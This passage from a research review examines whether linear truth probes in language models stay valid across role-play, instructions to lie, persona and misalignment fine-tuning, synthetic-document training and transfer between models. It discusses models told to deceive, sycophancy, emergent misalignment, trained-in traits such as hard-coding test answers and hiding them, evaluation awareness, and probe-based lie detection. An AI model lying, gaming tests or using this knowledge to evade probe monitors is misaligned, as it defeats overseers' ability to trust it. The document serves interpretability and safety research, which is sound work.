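| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, with forced-opposite questions and a third topic | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the forced-opposite questions, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still match the facts. When the training data included these questions, the probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in each of three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

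Role-play therefore does not flip every truth direction, even in the model that Lampinen and colleagues used. Their probe was trained similarly but did flip. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Von Klinski and colleagues used a single question and answer rather than a long conversation. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant reliably answered correctly, whereas Gemma got 22% of the chakra questions wrong from the start. They also read the hidden state at a marker that ends the reply. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation would show which of these differences matters.

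### What a refit would add

Refitting the probe within the conversation could show whether the model still distinguishes the facts from the character's view. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first representing whether an answer fits the character's view and the second whether it is true. Right answers to general questions lie at (1, 1) and wrong ones at (−1, −1). After the conversation, right answers about chakras lie at (−1, 1) and wrong ones at (1, −1). A frozen probe with weights (1, 0) then scores right answers 2 points higher than wrong ones on general questions and 2 points lower on chakra questions.

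Refitting the probe on the chakra questions alone could give weights of (−1, 1), which classify them perfectly. But refitting would also work if the model had kept no separate record of the facts. The second entry would then copy the first, so right answers about chakras would lie at (−1, −1) and wrong ones at (1, 1), and weights of (−1, 0) would separate them.

Refitting the probe on both kinds of question is more informative. If the model has kept the facts, weights of (0, 1) give both sets a margin of 2. Otherwise, right answers about chakras have the same coordinates as wrong answers to general questions, and no probe can classify both correctly. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the probe could also succeed by adding a direction specific to chakras. Researchers should therefore fit the probe on some conversations and test it on a conversation about a different subject.

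*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with refitting probes in one context at a time. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to be deceptive, its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes refit under that instruction could still predict the answer the instruction called for, and Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and reverses them later. But that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects only the model's upcoming answer would do just as well.

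In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared refitted directions layer by layer. They calculated the class-mean difference between true and false statements twice, once with a prompt telling the model to be honest and once with a prompt telling it to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel at first, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

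Two fixed directions could also produce this apparent rotation. Let $t$ be the difference that truth makes to the hidden state, and $a$ the difference that the coming answer makes. Honest prompts give a class-mean difference of $t + a$, and lying prompts give $t - a$. The class-mean differences for affirmative and negated statements had the same form, with $t_G$ and $t_P$ in place of $t$ and $a$, so the same cosine formula applies if $t$ and $a$ are perpendicular. With $t$ at length 1, the cosine is 0.92 when $a$ has length 0.2, 0 when it has length 1, and −0.8 when it has length 3. If $a$ grew as the model prepared its answer, the two class-mean differences would go from nearly parallel to nearly opposite, even though neither $t$ nor $a$ turned. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model obeyed, so truth and answer were always opposed under the lying prompts. A probe fitted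 on both kinds of prompt could test this explanation.

Adarsh and colleagues measured the angle between a model's truth directions with and without a passage of ordinary text. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and in three of their four models it grew again in the later layers. The contradiction may therefore have more effect as the model approaches its answer. But these are averages of angles for single statements, and they don't show whether a probe's score would have flipped.

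### How far the results reach

Lampinen and colleagues asked many questions but used few conversations, because each conversation needed its own set. Averaging over questions removes some noise but cannot correct for the peculiarities of one script. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores can vary within a single conversation. The researchers had two copies of a model debate subjective choices for ten rounds and tracked a direction that separated agreement from disagreement. Depending on the model and subject, the score switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns. Random scores would do so about two thirds of the time. Averaged across conversations, the scores followed a much smoother curve.

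The factuality scores also come from hidden states over answers the researchers had already filled in, so we can't conclude from them that the direction caused the model's own answers. The question may also have changed the role the model was playing. And the right answers about a model's consciousness are more open to dispute than those about the size of the Earth.

Lampinen and colleagues did not find the mechanism behind the flips, but Yang and colleagues partly explain what happens when a model is told to lie. They took the average outputs of selected attention heads under lying prompts and inserted them into a run with an honest prompt. A few heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers, and the truth direction rotated as they inserted outputs from more heads. Randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and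 the false answers have a common cause, not that one causes the other. Repeating the experiment with heads from the chakras conversation could show whether a long conversation works through the same parts of the model as a direct instruction to lie.

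## Does a direction survive further training?

Unlike a conversation, training changes a model's weights, so the same sentence can produce a different hidden state afterwards, even with no preceding text. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model through several rounds of further training called post-training. Researchers often fine-tune the chat model again. Anyone who fits a truth probe once and reuses it on later versions assumes that its direction still works after this training.

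A frozen probe alone cannot test this assumption, because its scores can change if the hidden states move, the axis rotates, or both.

Comparing the original probe with a refitted one doesn't fully separate the causes either, as Ravulapalli and Chadha warned. A crossed design, which tests both probes on the model before and after further training, provides more evidence.

### Characters trained into the weights

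Sturgeon and colleagues used this design on Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned a separate model to play each of 30 characters. Fifteen were historical (such as Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist), ten fictional and five contemporary. They trained each model on 300 questions answered in character. The historical models stayed in character in 98.4% of replies to questions about who they were.

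The researchers fitted one probe to the neutral model and one to each persona model, using the same 1,600 true and false statements. At layer 30, the persona probes averaged 96% accuracy on held-out statements. Their cosine similarity with the neutral probe was about 0.97, an angle of 14°. The researchers then scored 14,400 statements with every combination of model and probe. The table gives the average scores.

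| | Neutral probe | Persona model's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Persona training lowered the average score by 0.351 when measured with the neutral probe and by 0.289 when measured with the persona probes. The difference of 0.062, which is the interaction between model and probe, is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but only about a fifth of the average effect of training. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the direction is largely but not perfectly preserved.

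Changing the probe lowered the average score by 0.395, more than training the model did, even though the two probes' weights were nearly parallel. The probes therefore have different zero points, so a raw score of −1 means different things under each.

The interaction is a weaker test of the axis than it looks. Let $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_1$ be the average hidden states in the neutral and persona models, and let $w_0$, $b_0$ and $w_1$, $b_1$ be the two probes. The interaction is

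$$\big[(w_1^{\top}\bar h_1 + b_1) - (w_0^{\top}\bar h_1 + b_0)\big] - \big[(w_1^{\top}\bar h_0 + b_1) - (w_0^{\top}\bar h_0 + b_0)\big] = (w_1 - w_0)^{\top}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)$$

The interaction reflects a change in the weights only if that change lies along the shift in the average hidden state. In the earlier two-dimensional example where the axis turns by 90°, the twenty statements average (0, 0) both before and after, so the interaction is exactly zero even though the frozen probe has fallen to chance. Four AUROCs would have been more informative than four averages. The cosine is better evidence that the direction survived, as is the rank correlation of 0.99 between the two probes' scores on the Darwin model.

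The layer also matters. At layer 56, the average cosine for the historical characters was 0.82, an angle of 35°. Layer 30 may be a poor place to measure truth in this model. On chat-formatted statements, the neutral probe, which was trained on plain text, fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. If the crossed scores came from chat-formatted statements, as the study's other scores did, they are weak evidence about truth.

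### Do these models treat their claims as true?

Sturgeon and colleagues tested false claims that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Persona training raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86 after training.

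The models' behaviour fits this. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the models defended their character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time and true statements 64.9% of the time. They often backed down while staying in character. So persona training mostly changed what the models said rather than what they treated as true. The interaction gives little reason to doubt this, because the rescaling removes constant differences between probes and the behavioural tests don't use a probe. But a score of 0.43 is close to halfway, so it doesn't show that the models clearly represented these claims as false.

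Two other kinds of training changed the model more deeply. Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. For emergent misalignment, the table shows the shift for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators.

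| Training | Cosine with original probe (layer 56) | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Later reasoning fits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.82 | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Some of the last row's behaviour is general stubbornness, because the misaligned models also defended harmless falsehoods at high rates.

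Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine of 0.97 between the probe directions before and after persona training, and 0.58 for emergent misalignment. They suggest that persona training selects a role while emergent misalignment reshapes a worldview. But the two cosines come from different layers, and at layer 56, where emergent misalignment gives 0.58, persona training gives 0.82. Open Character Training also turned the direction furthest, yet it moved the claims less than emergent misalignment did. How far a direction turns is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

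Open Character Training also shows that the choice of scale can greatly change the result. At layer 56, scores for the characters' false beliefs rose by 0.20 relative to matched falsehoods when each model had its own probe. The rise was 0.04 with the original probe and its original scale, but 0.39 when the original direction was rescaled using the trained model's scores on known true and false statements. True and false statements had probably moved closer together along the old direction, so the same difference became a larger share of the gap between them.

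For emergent misalignment, frozen and refitted probes agree more closely on which way statements moved. In three models, statements denying atrocities moved towards "true" by 0.16 to 0.41 with refitted probes and by 0.48 to 0.53 with frozen ones. The probe direction changed during training, but the statements also moved along the original direction. The frozen figures may be too high because they would include any general rise in scores.

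### Beliefs installed with synthetic documents

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as company letters and news articles. The documents described an AI system with an unusual trait, for example a strong concern for animals. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on these documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the chat model, a method they call grafting. The usual method trains the chat model on the documents directly.

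They fitted truth probes to the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 statements about cities, number comparisons, Spanish vocabulary and general facts, and then froze the probes. They fitted one at every layer at least 40% of the way through the model and planned to keep those with a training AUROC of at least 0.95. All 25 eligible layers in Qwen3-14B and all 49 in Llama-3.3-70B passed. In a harder test, they trained probes on three of the subjects and tested them on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama.

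The next table shows how well the frozen probes still separated true from false statements in each modified model, measured by AUROC averaged over the layers. The statements were in chat format without a system prompt.

| Trait in the documents | Qwen, grafted | Qwen, trained directly | Llama, grafted | Llama, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
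| Concern for animals | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic safety researchers | 0.924 | 0.835 | 0.981 | 0.940 |
| Self-promotion | 0.960 | 0.930 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Hard-coding answers to software tests | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.908 |

The probes kept most of their accuracy, and grafting did less damage than direct training in all eight comparisons. But we can't tell from the scores what changed. Direct training lowered Qwen's average score from 0.978 to 0.899. Assuming the probe's outputs for true and false statements follow bell curves, the average would fall this much if the direction turned by about 50°, or if the direction stayed the same but the gap between true and false statements shrank by 37% relative to their scatter.

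Further training did not always increase drift. When Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the directly trained Qwen models again, on conversations in which the assistant hid its trait, the average rose from 0.899 to 0.949.

The frozen probes did worse on claims about what exists. Nutter and colleagues scored statements such as "Marie Curie exists in the real world" for 146 real, fictional and newly invented people, places, companies and objects. In Qwen, the AUROC for separating the real ones from the rest fell from 0.844 in the unmodified model to 0.753 after grafting and to 0.649 after direct training. In Llama it barely fell.

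This could be a correct reading of a changed belief, because Qwen's answers changed too. After direct training, the probability Qwen gave to "real" rose from about 6% to 60% for invented names and stayed at about 91% for real ones. The frozen probe's average score rose only from 45% to 50% for invented names and fell from 76% to 60% for real ones. The gap between the two groups shrank on both measures, but the change came from the invented names in Qwen's answers and mostly from the real names in the probe's scores. A general drop in the probe's scores could explain part of this difference. Refitting the probe in each modified model, using the ordinary factual statements, would help test that.

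### From base model to chat model

Full post-training uses far more data than 300 answers in character, but the truth direction for plain facts seems to survive it well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions, computed as differences between class means, in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The truth directions were very similar, and a direction from one version could steer the other. The directions for refusing harmful requests differed, and one taken from a base model had limited effect in its chat model.

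Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the base and post-trained versions of models while the models judged true and false statements. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change when they looked at how directions relate to each other. They trained probes on all their kinds of ordinary truth except ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic answers. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B to 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. The probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophancy were also less similar in the chat models. They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

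Both results can be right if the direction for ordinary facts stays the same while the one for sycophancy rotates away from it. Du and colleagues would then see stability, and Ying and colleagues would see a drop in transfer. Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes in each model, so their comparison doesn't show which direction moved.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers penalised large weights more strongly. It is also hard to compare the probes because the sycophantic examples come from a model's own changes of answer. If each version supplied its own examples, the two probes used different data, and if both used the chat model's answers, the base model was processing text it might never have written.

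*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two Olmo models, using probes that detect whether the model is being tested. The directions from the three post-trained stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with the base model's direction. Most of the change in direction had therefore happened by the end of the first post-training stage, when the model learns from example answers.

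#### When a turn does no harm

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on four base models and two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The class-mean difference turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the frozen base-model probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

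A turn can be harmless if the class averages gain a difference in a new direction without losing the old one. For example, if the difference between the averages changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6), it turns by 31°, but a frozen probe with weights (1, 0) still measures the same gap between the classes. In the earlier example of a 90° turn, the old difference disappeared. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, and in the models trained on written reasoning, these turned about as much as the safety directions. A 30° turn may therefore be an ordinary side effect of this kind of training.

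The amount of change varies a lot even within one type of training. Tsatsos found reinforcement-learning versions of the same base models whose hidden states had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the originals, but *Beyond Fixed Directions* reports that reinforcement learning rotated a class-mean difference by about 63°.

A probe that keeps working after the model changes may still be measuring the wrong thing. On a separate set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so the directions that survived the change of model probably partly represent alarming language.

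### Refitting and the missing comparisons

Researchers who train models with probe scores expect frozen probes to become unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* therefore continues training its probes after each update to the model. Training on probe scores tests a direction's stability more harshly than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it directly optimizes the probe's score.

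*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new truth probes to successive versions of OLMo-3 7B. With a million labels, their error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model, and post-training lowered it further. Truth became easier to read, but because each version got a new probe, these results don't show whether the direction stayed the same.

The evidence that a truth direction survives further training is strongest for light fine-tuning and plain facts. To test whether it also survives full post-training, researchers would need to fit a truth probe on a base model, freeze it, fit a second probe on the chat model, and report the AUROC of both probes on both models. They would need to use the same factual and sycophantic texts throughout and repeat the test at several layers. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on an equal amount of unrelated text would show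 how far the direction turns under any training. The OLMo-3 versions would be a good place to start because they cover base training and each stage of post-training.

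## What can persist when no single axis does

Even if no direction keeps its meaning through a long conversation or a round of training, other features of the hidden states might last. A direction might stay reliable within a small region. The distances between hidden states might stay the same while every axis rotates. Or a rule might convert positions in the old space into positions in the new one.

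### Probes that work only nearby

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where the right answer is a number on a scale. They drew whole numbers between 0 and 999 at random from a bell curve, listed them in a prompt and had Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. Sarfati and colleagues call this the model's belief about where the numbers come from and describe it by its mean and standard deviation.

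When the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the hidden states lay along a smooth but strongly curved line. They did so again when the spread varied with the mean fixed at 500. When both estimates vary, the states form a curved surface, or belief manifold. Models from two other families, LFM and OLMo, had similar curves.

A two-dimensional example shows why a single direction can fail as a coordinate along a curve. Suppose that the hidden states for means of 300 to 700 are evenly spaced along a half-circle, from (1, 0) for 300 through (0, 1) for 500 to (−1, 0) for 700. A probe with weights (0, 1) separates neighbouring means well near 300, where the half-circle runs upwards, but is almost useless for this near 500, where the half-circle runs sideways. The half-circle runs downwards near 700, so the probe ranks 700 below 650. It also gives 400 and 600 the same score,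 0.71. So the direction (0, 1) is a good coordinate between 300 and 500, but not for the whole curve.

A linear field probe, an idea that Yocum and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the single weight vector with a family of them, one for each value on the scale:

$$f(h, \mu) = \Psi(\mu)^{\top}h$$

$\Psi(\mu)$ is the weight vector for the value $\mu$, and the reading is the value whose weights give the highest score. On the half-circle, the weights for each mean can be that mean's position. A hidden state at 400 then scores 1 with the weights for 400, 0.92 with those for 350 and 450, and 0 with those for 600.

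Sarfati and colleagues trained such a family at every layer for nine means spaced 50 apart. It picked the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. The weights also changed smoothly from one mean to the next. There would be no reason to expect this smooth change in a probe for unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

In the interpolation test, Sarfati and colleagues predicted the weights for one mean from the weights for its neighbours and compared the prediction with the trained weights. On the half-circle, the average of the weights for 300 and 400 is (0.85, 0.35), which points in exactly the same direction as the weights for 350. They report that interpolation also works in Llama, so the probes belong to one continuous family. However, an independent rerun with their code got much lower similarities in this test, although it reproduced most of their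 other results.

They also trained a probe to separate 300 from 350 and applied it unchanged to other neighbouring pairs. Its performance declined on more distant pairs, which they take as a sign of curvature. But they appear to have measured accuracy, which would decline even if the values lay on a straight line. A cut-off between 300 and 350 puts 600 and 650 on the same side, so accuracy on that pair would be 50%. AUROC would have been a better test because it needs no cut-off.

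Steering gives stronger evidence that the curve matters. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first added half the difference between the average hidden states for 300 and 700. On the half-circle, this leads to (0, 0), which is off the curve. In Llama, the mean of the output reached 500, but its spread became far too large. When they moved the hidden state along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100. Steering with the family of probe weights also kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

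A position on the surface can change for good reason. When the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after the first thousand, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly. Its estimate of the spread first grew, then took about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one unchanging bell curve would have adapted much more slowly. After 300 new numbers, that observer's estimate of the mean would be only

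$$\frac{1000 \times 300 + 300 \times 700}{1300} \approx 392$$

An observer can use a linear field probe to say that a hidden state fits an estimate of 350 better than one of 400, at a given layer and for this kind of prompt. A single local probe supports that comparison only if the observer already knows roughly where on the curve the state lies. Nobody has shown that the surface stays in place when the conversation or the model changes. Observers also have to map it point by point, because Sarfati and colleagues could not predict the average hidden states for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the separate effects of each.

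It is unclear how far this carries over to truth. Confidence in a statement varies by degrees, so it might also follow a curve. But truth directions that work in only some subjects are local in a different sense, because subjects like geography and medicine don't lie on a scale along which one could interpolate. The number experiment also treats the model's output probabilities as its belief, so it can't address cases where the two might differ.

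### Distances instead of axes

A family of local probes still has to be fitted separately in each model. In the 1990s, philosophers of mind debated whether minds could be compared without matching their axes. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a mental state is its position in a space of possible neural activity, so that states with similar meanings lie close together. One of his examples, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, is a space of faces in which each axis stands for a property that affects how alike faces look, such as nose width.

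Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can have similar positions only if the positions are in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties, and we can establish that only if we already know when two minds represent the same thing. They wrote that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". Researchers who compare probe directions in two models face a version of this problem, since the 500th entry of one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th entry of another's.

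Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the axes need not match. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same things if the distances among the points in one space follow the same pattern as those in the other. The table illustrates this with four statements. The first entry of each hidden state originally depends on the city, and the second depends on whether the statement is true. The whole space then rotates by 90°.

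| Statement | Hidden state before | Hidden state after |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 6) | (−6, 1) |
| Oslo is in Norway. | (4, 6) | (−6, 4) |
| Paris is in Australia. | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Oslo is in Sweden. | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |

Every number in the table changes. A frozen probe with weights (0, 1) separated true from false before the rotation, but now it separates Oslo from Paris. Yet all six distances between statements stay the same. The two true statements are still 3 apart, as are the two false ones. The two statements about each city are 4 apart, and statements that differ in both city and truth value are 5 apart.

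Laakso and Cottrell compared two networks by giving both the same $m$ inputs, computing the $m(m-1)/2$ distances between pairs of hidden states in each, and correlating the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each group of networks received the samples in one of four numerical formats. Correlations between networks with the same format but different random starting weights were above 0.87. For three of the four formats, correlations between groups were also above 0.8, although the inputs in these formats were already fairly similar to one another. A second experiment used two formats and networks with 3 to 10 hidden units.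 The average correlation was 0.93 within each format but only about 0.3 between them, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

Churchland called this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. It does answer the narrower complaint that nobody could compare spaces with different axes. But these networks had all learned the same five labels, and any network that learns them will put reds near reds and far from blues. This grouping alone could produce much of the correlation, so the figures may overstate how similarly the networks represent individual shades.

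Neuroscience has a similar matching problem, because it is often unclear which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recorded brain cell. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed this by comparing distances. The method is now common, but it has produced conflicting results about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that these conflicts may arise because researchers draw unjustified conclusions about mechanism from matching distances.

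### What a pattern of distances leaves open

In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore argued that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. An axis of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while an axis of a semantic space is a property such as nose width. Even a perfect method for matching brain states would not show that the matched states have the same content, and Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had no separate argument for that.

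They imagined two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on the three shared axes, but it would be odd to call them the same. Laakso and Cottrell's method could detect this difference if the test included living things, because rocks would be closer to turtles in one space than in the other. If the test included only minerals, the two spaces might match perfectly. As with the Mahalanobis cosine, a claim that two spaces match holds only for the items compared.

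Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content is enough. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. We therefore couldn't infer from a correlation of 0.93 between two models whether a particular hidden state represents the exact claim we care about.

A more basic objection is that many different contents can share one pattern of distances. If each true statement in the table swaps places with the false statement about the same city, all six distances stay the same. The pattern therefore can't show which pair is true. It can't even show that the points represent statements about cities, since four colours or four chess positions could have the same arrangement.

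A larger and less regular set of points would rule out many such swaps, but reversing the sign of every number in every hidden state never changes the distances between them. If a conversation reversed the truth axis for every statement, as opposite day seemed to do, comparing distances might show no change. The method is better at detecting when particular statements move. If only the statements about Oslo swapped places, the distance between the two true statements would grow from 3 to 5.

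Ordinary distances also change when a relabelling stretches the space. Lee and Kondor's theorem allows any invertible matrix $A$, including one that triples the second entry, which would increase the distance between the two statements about Paris from 4 to 12. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by taking the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states into account:

$$d(h_1, h_2)^2 = (h_1 - h_2)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h_1 - h_2)$$

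The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under a relabelling because the matrices cancel, as they do in the Mahalanobis cosine. But it magnifies directions in which the hidden states barely vary, which may be mostly noise, and estimating $\Sigma^{-1}$ directly requires more texts than the hidden state has dimensions.

Distances thus show whether a statement has kept its place among a particular set of other statements or moved relative to them. To conclude that the model treats the statement as true, an observer also needs anchors, which are other statements whose status is already known. The observer could then check whether the new statement lies closer to the known truths than to the known falsehoods. This comparison works only if the anchors have kept their own status, which the distances can't guarantee.

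### Translating between two models

One can also estimate how the two sets of axes are related. Sadeghi and Becker did this for pairs of models from their study of probing and steering. They ran 12,800 neutral texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, through LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. For each pair they fitted a linear map that predicts the hidden state of model B from that of model A:

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + c_{A\to B}$$

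The fitting used no labels for truth or sentiment. The map from B to A was fitted separately because a matrix between spaces with different numbers of dimensions has no inverse.

Probes and steering vectors convert differently when the coordinates of a hidden state change. Suppose the second entry of a hidden state is a length, and someone changes its unit from centimetres to millimetres. A push of 1 centimetre becomes a push of 10 millimetres, so that entry of the steering vector is multiplied by 10. But a probe that added 1 point per centimetre must now add 0.1 points per millimetre, so its weight is divided by 10. If the probe and the steering vector were both (1, 1) before the change, they are now (1, 0.1) and (1, 10), which are 79° apart. A pure rotation would keep them aligned, because it turns both in the same way.

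The general rules follow from the maps. Pushing A's hidden state by $\delta_A$ changes the predicted state of B by

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta_A) + c_{A\to B} - (M_{A\to B}\,h_A + c_{A\to B}) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$$

A probe from A has to score states from B, so one first translates those states back into A's space:

$$w_A^{\top}h_A \approx w_A^{\top}(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + c_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)^{\top}h_B + w_A^{\top}c_{B\to A}$$

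The weights for B are therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. The last term is a constant, so it does not affect AUROC.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models, which gives twelve cases. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.96, the transferred probe would have one between 0.87 and 0.92. The transferred class-mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own. In 11 of the 12 cases, this share was smaller than the share of above-chance AUROC that the probe kept.

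The probe result is impressive for maps fitted without truth labels, but the comparison with steering is less certain. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so it understates the probes' losses. When Sadeghi and Becker converted it to the gap between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79% of that gap. They still did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. The cases also come from only three models, so they are not independent. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in held-out neutral texts but only 13% to 47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so poor maps may account for part of the loss in steering.

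Using the wrong conversion rule greatly weakened transfer. Probes transferred into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC under the probe rule, but between −10% and 17% under the steering rule. Gemma's class-mean differences steered the other two models at 62% to 81% of full strength under the steering rule and had almost no effect under the probe rule. A map limited to rotations and reflections nevertheless transferred probes about as well as the full map in 10 of the 12 cases. For reading these two properties, the models' spaces apparently differ more in the orientation of their axes than in their scaling.

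A transferred direction can also work without matching the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.02 or lower with Gemma's class-mean difference, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own direction did. Successful transfer therefore shows that a direction functions similarly in both models, but not that the models share an axis.

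With such a map, an observer can score one model's hidden states on another model's scale. That scale may not measure belief, however, because any flaw in the original probe transfers too. For example, Gemma's class-mean difference was a poor truthfulness probe in Gemma and no better in the other models.

The same method could compare one model before and after training, or with and without a long conversation. If the axes had only rotated, a map fitted on unrelated texts should translate the old probe, and statements should keep their scores under the translated probe. If the model had changed whether it treats a statement as true, that statement's score would differ from the map's prediction by more than the usual error. This works only if the texts used to fit the map kept their meaning. If someone fitted the map on statements that had all switched from true to false, the map would include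 the reversal, and the translated scores would show no change. Researchers can't use the map to tell which texts are suitable for fitting it, so they have to justify that choice on other grounds.

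## From a probe reading to a claim about belief

A direction that kept its meaning everywhere would still only give scores. Getting from a high score to the claim that a model believes a statement takes an argument, which researchers often leave unstated:

1. The probe separates true statements from false ones.
2. Its direction means the same thing here as where researchers fitted it.
3. The model uses the position along this direction to produce its output.
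4. A position that a model uses in this way is a belief.
5. This statement scores high, so the model believes it.

The argument can be weak even if each of its four premises is probable. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a premise is false, the model might still believe the statement, but the probe reading would no longer be a good reason to think so.

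Lie detection depends on the inference from a probe reading to a belief. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a key strategy is to identify a model's beliefs from its internal states and look for outputs that contradict them. If the reading isn't a belief, an output that contradicts it need not be a lie.

### Truth and the properties that accompany it

A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this makes truth unusually hard to isolate. "We are morally responsible for our choices" can't go into a training set, because any label would be controversial. The true statements that can go in also tend to be commonly believed, socially acceptable to assert and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score as well as one that detected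 truth. The two probes would differ on contested questions. People most want a probe for those questions, but there are no labels to test it on them.

If a probe that tracks common opinion were used as a lie detector, it would flag a model that honestly reported an unpopular conclusion and pass a model that repeated a popular misconception it had internally rejected.

Researchers can break these associations one at a time, as they have with negated statements and with characters who reject established facts. Popular misconceptions can be used to separate truth from common belief. But this only works for properties that someone has thought of and can find counterexamples to. Acceptance by the scientific community may be impossible to separate from truth this way, because researchers rely on that community for many of their labels.

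A probe's scores can also be accurate without matching what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's tips. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he invests according to his own tips. A probe could extract accurate labels from a model's hidden states in the same way.

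### Searching without labels

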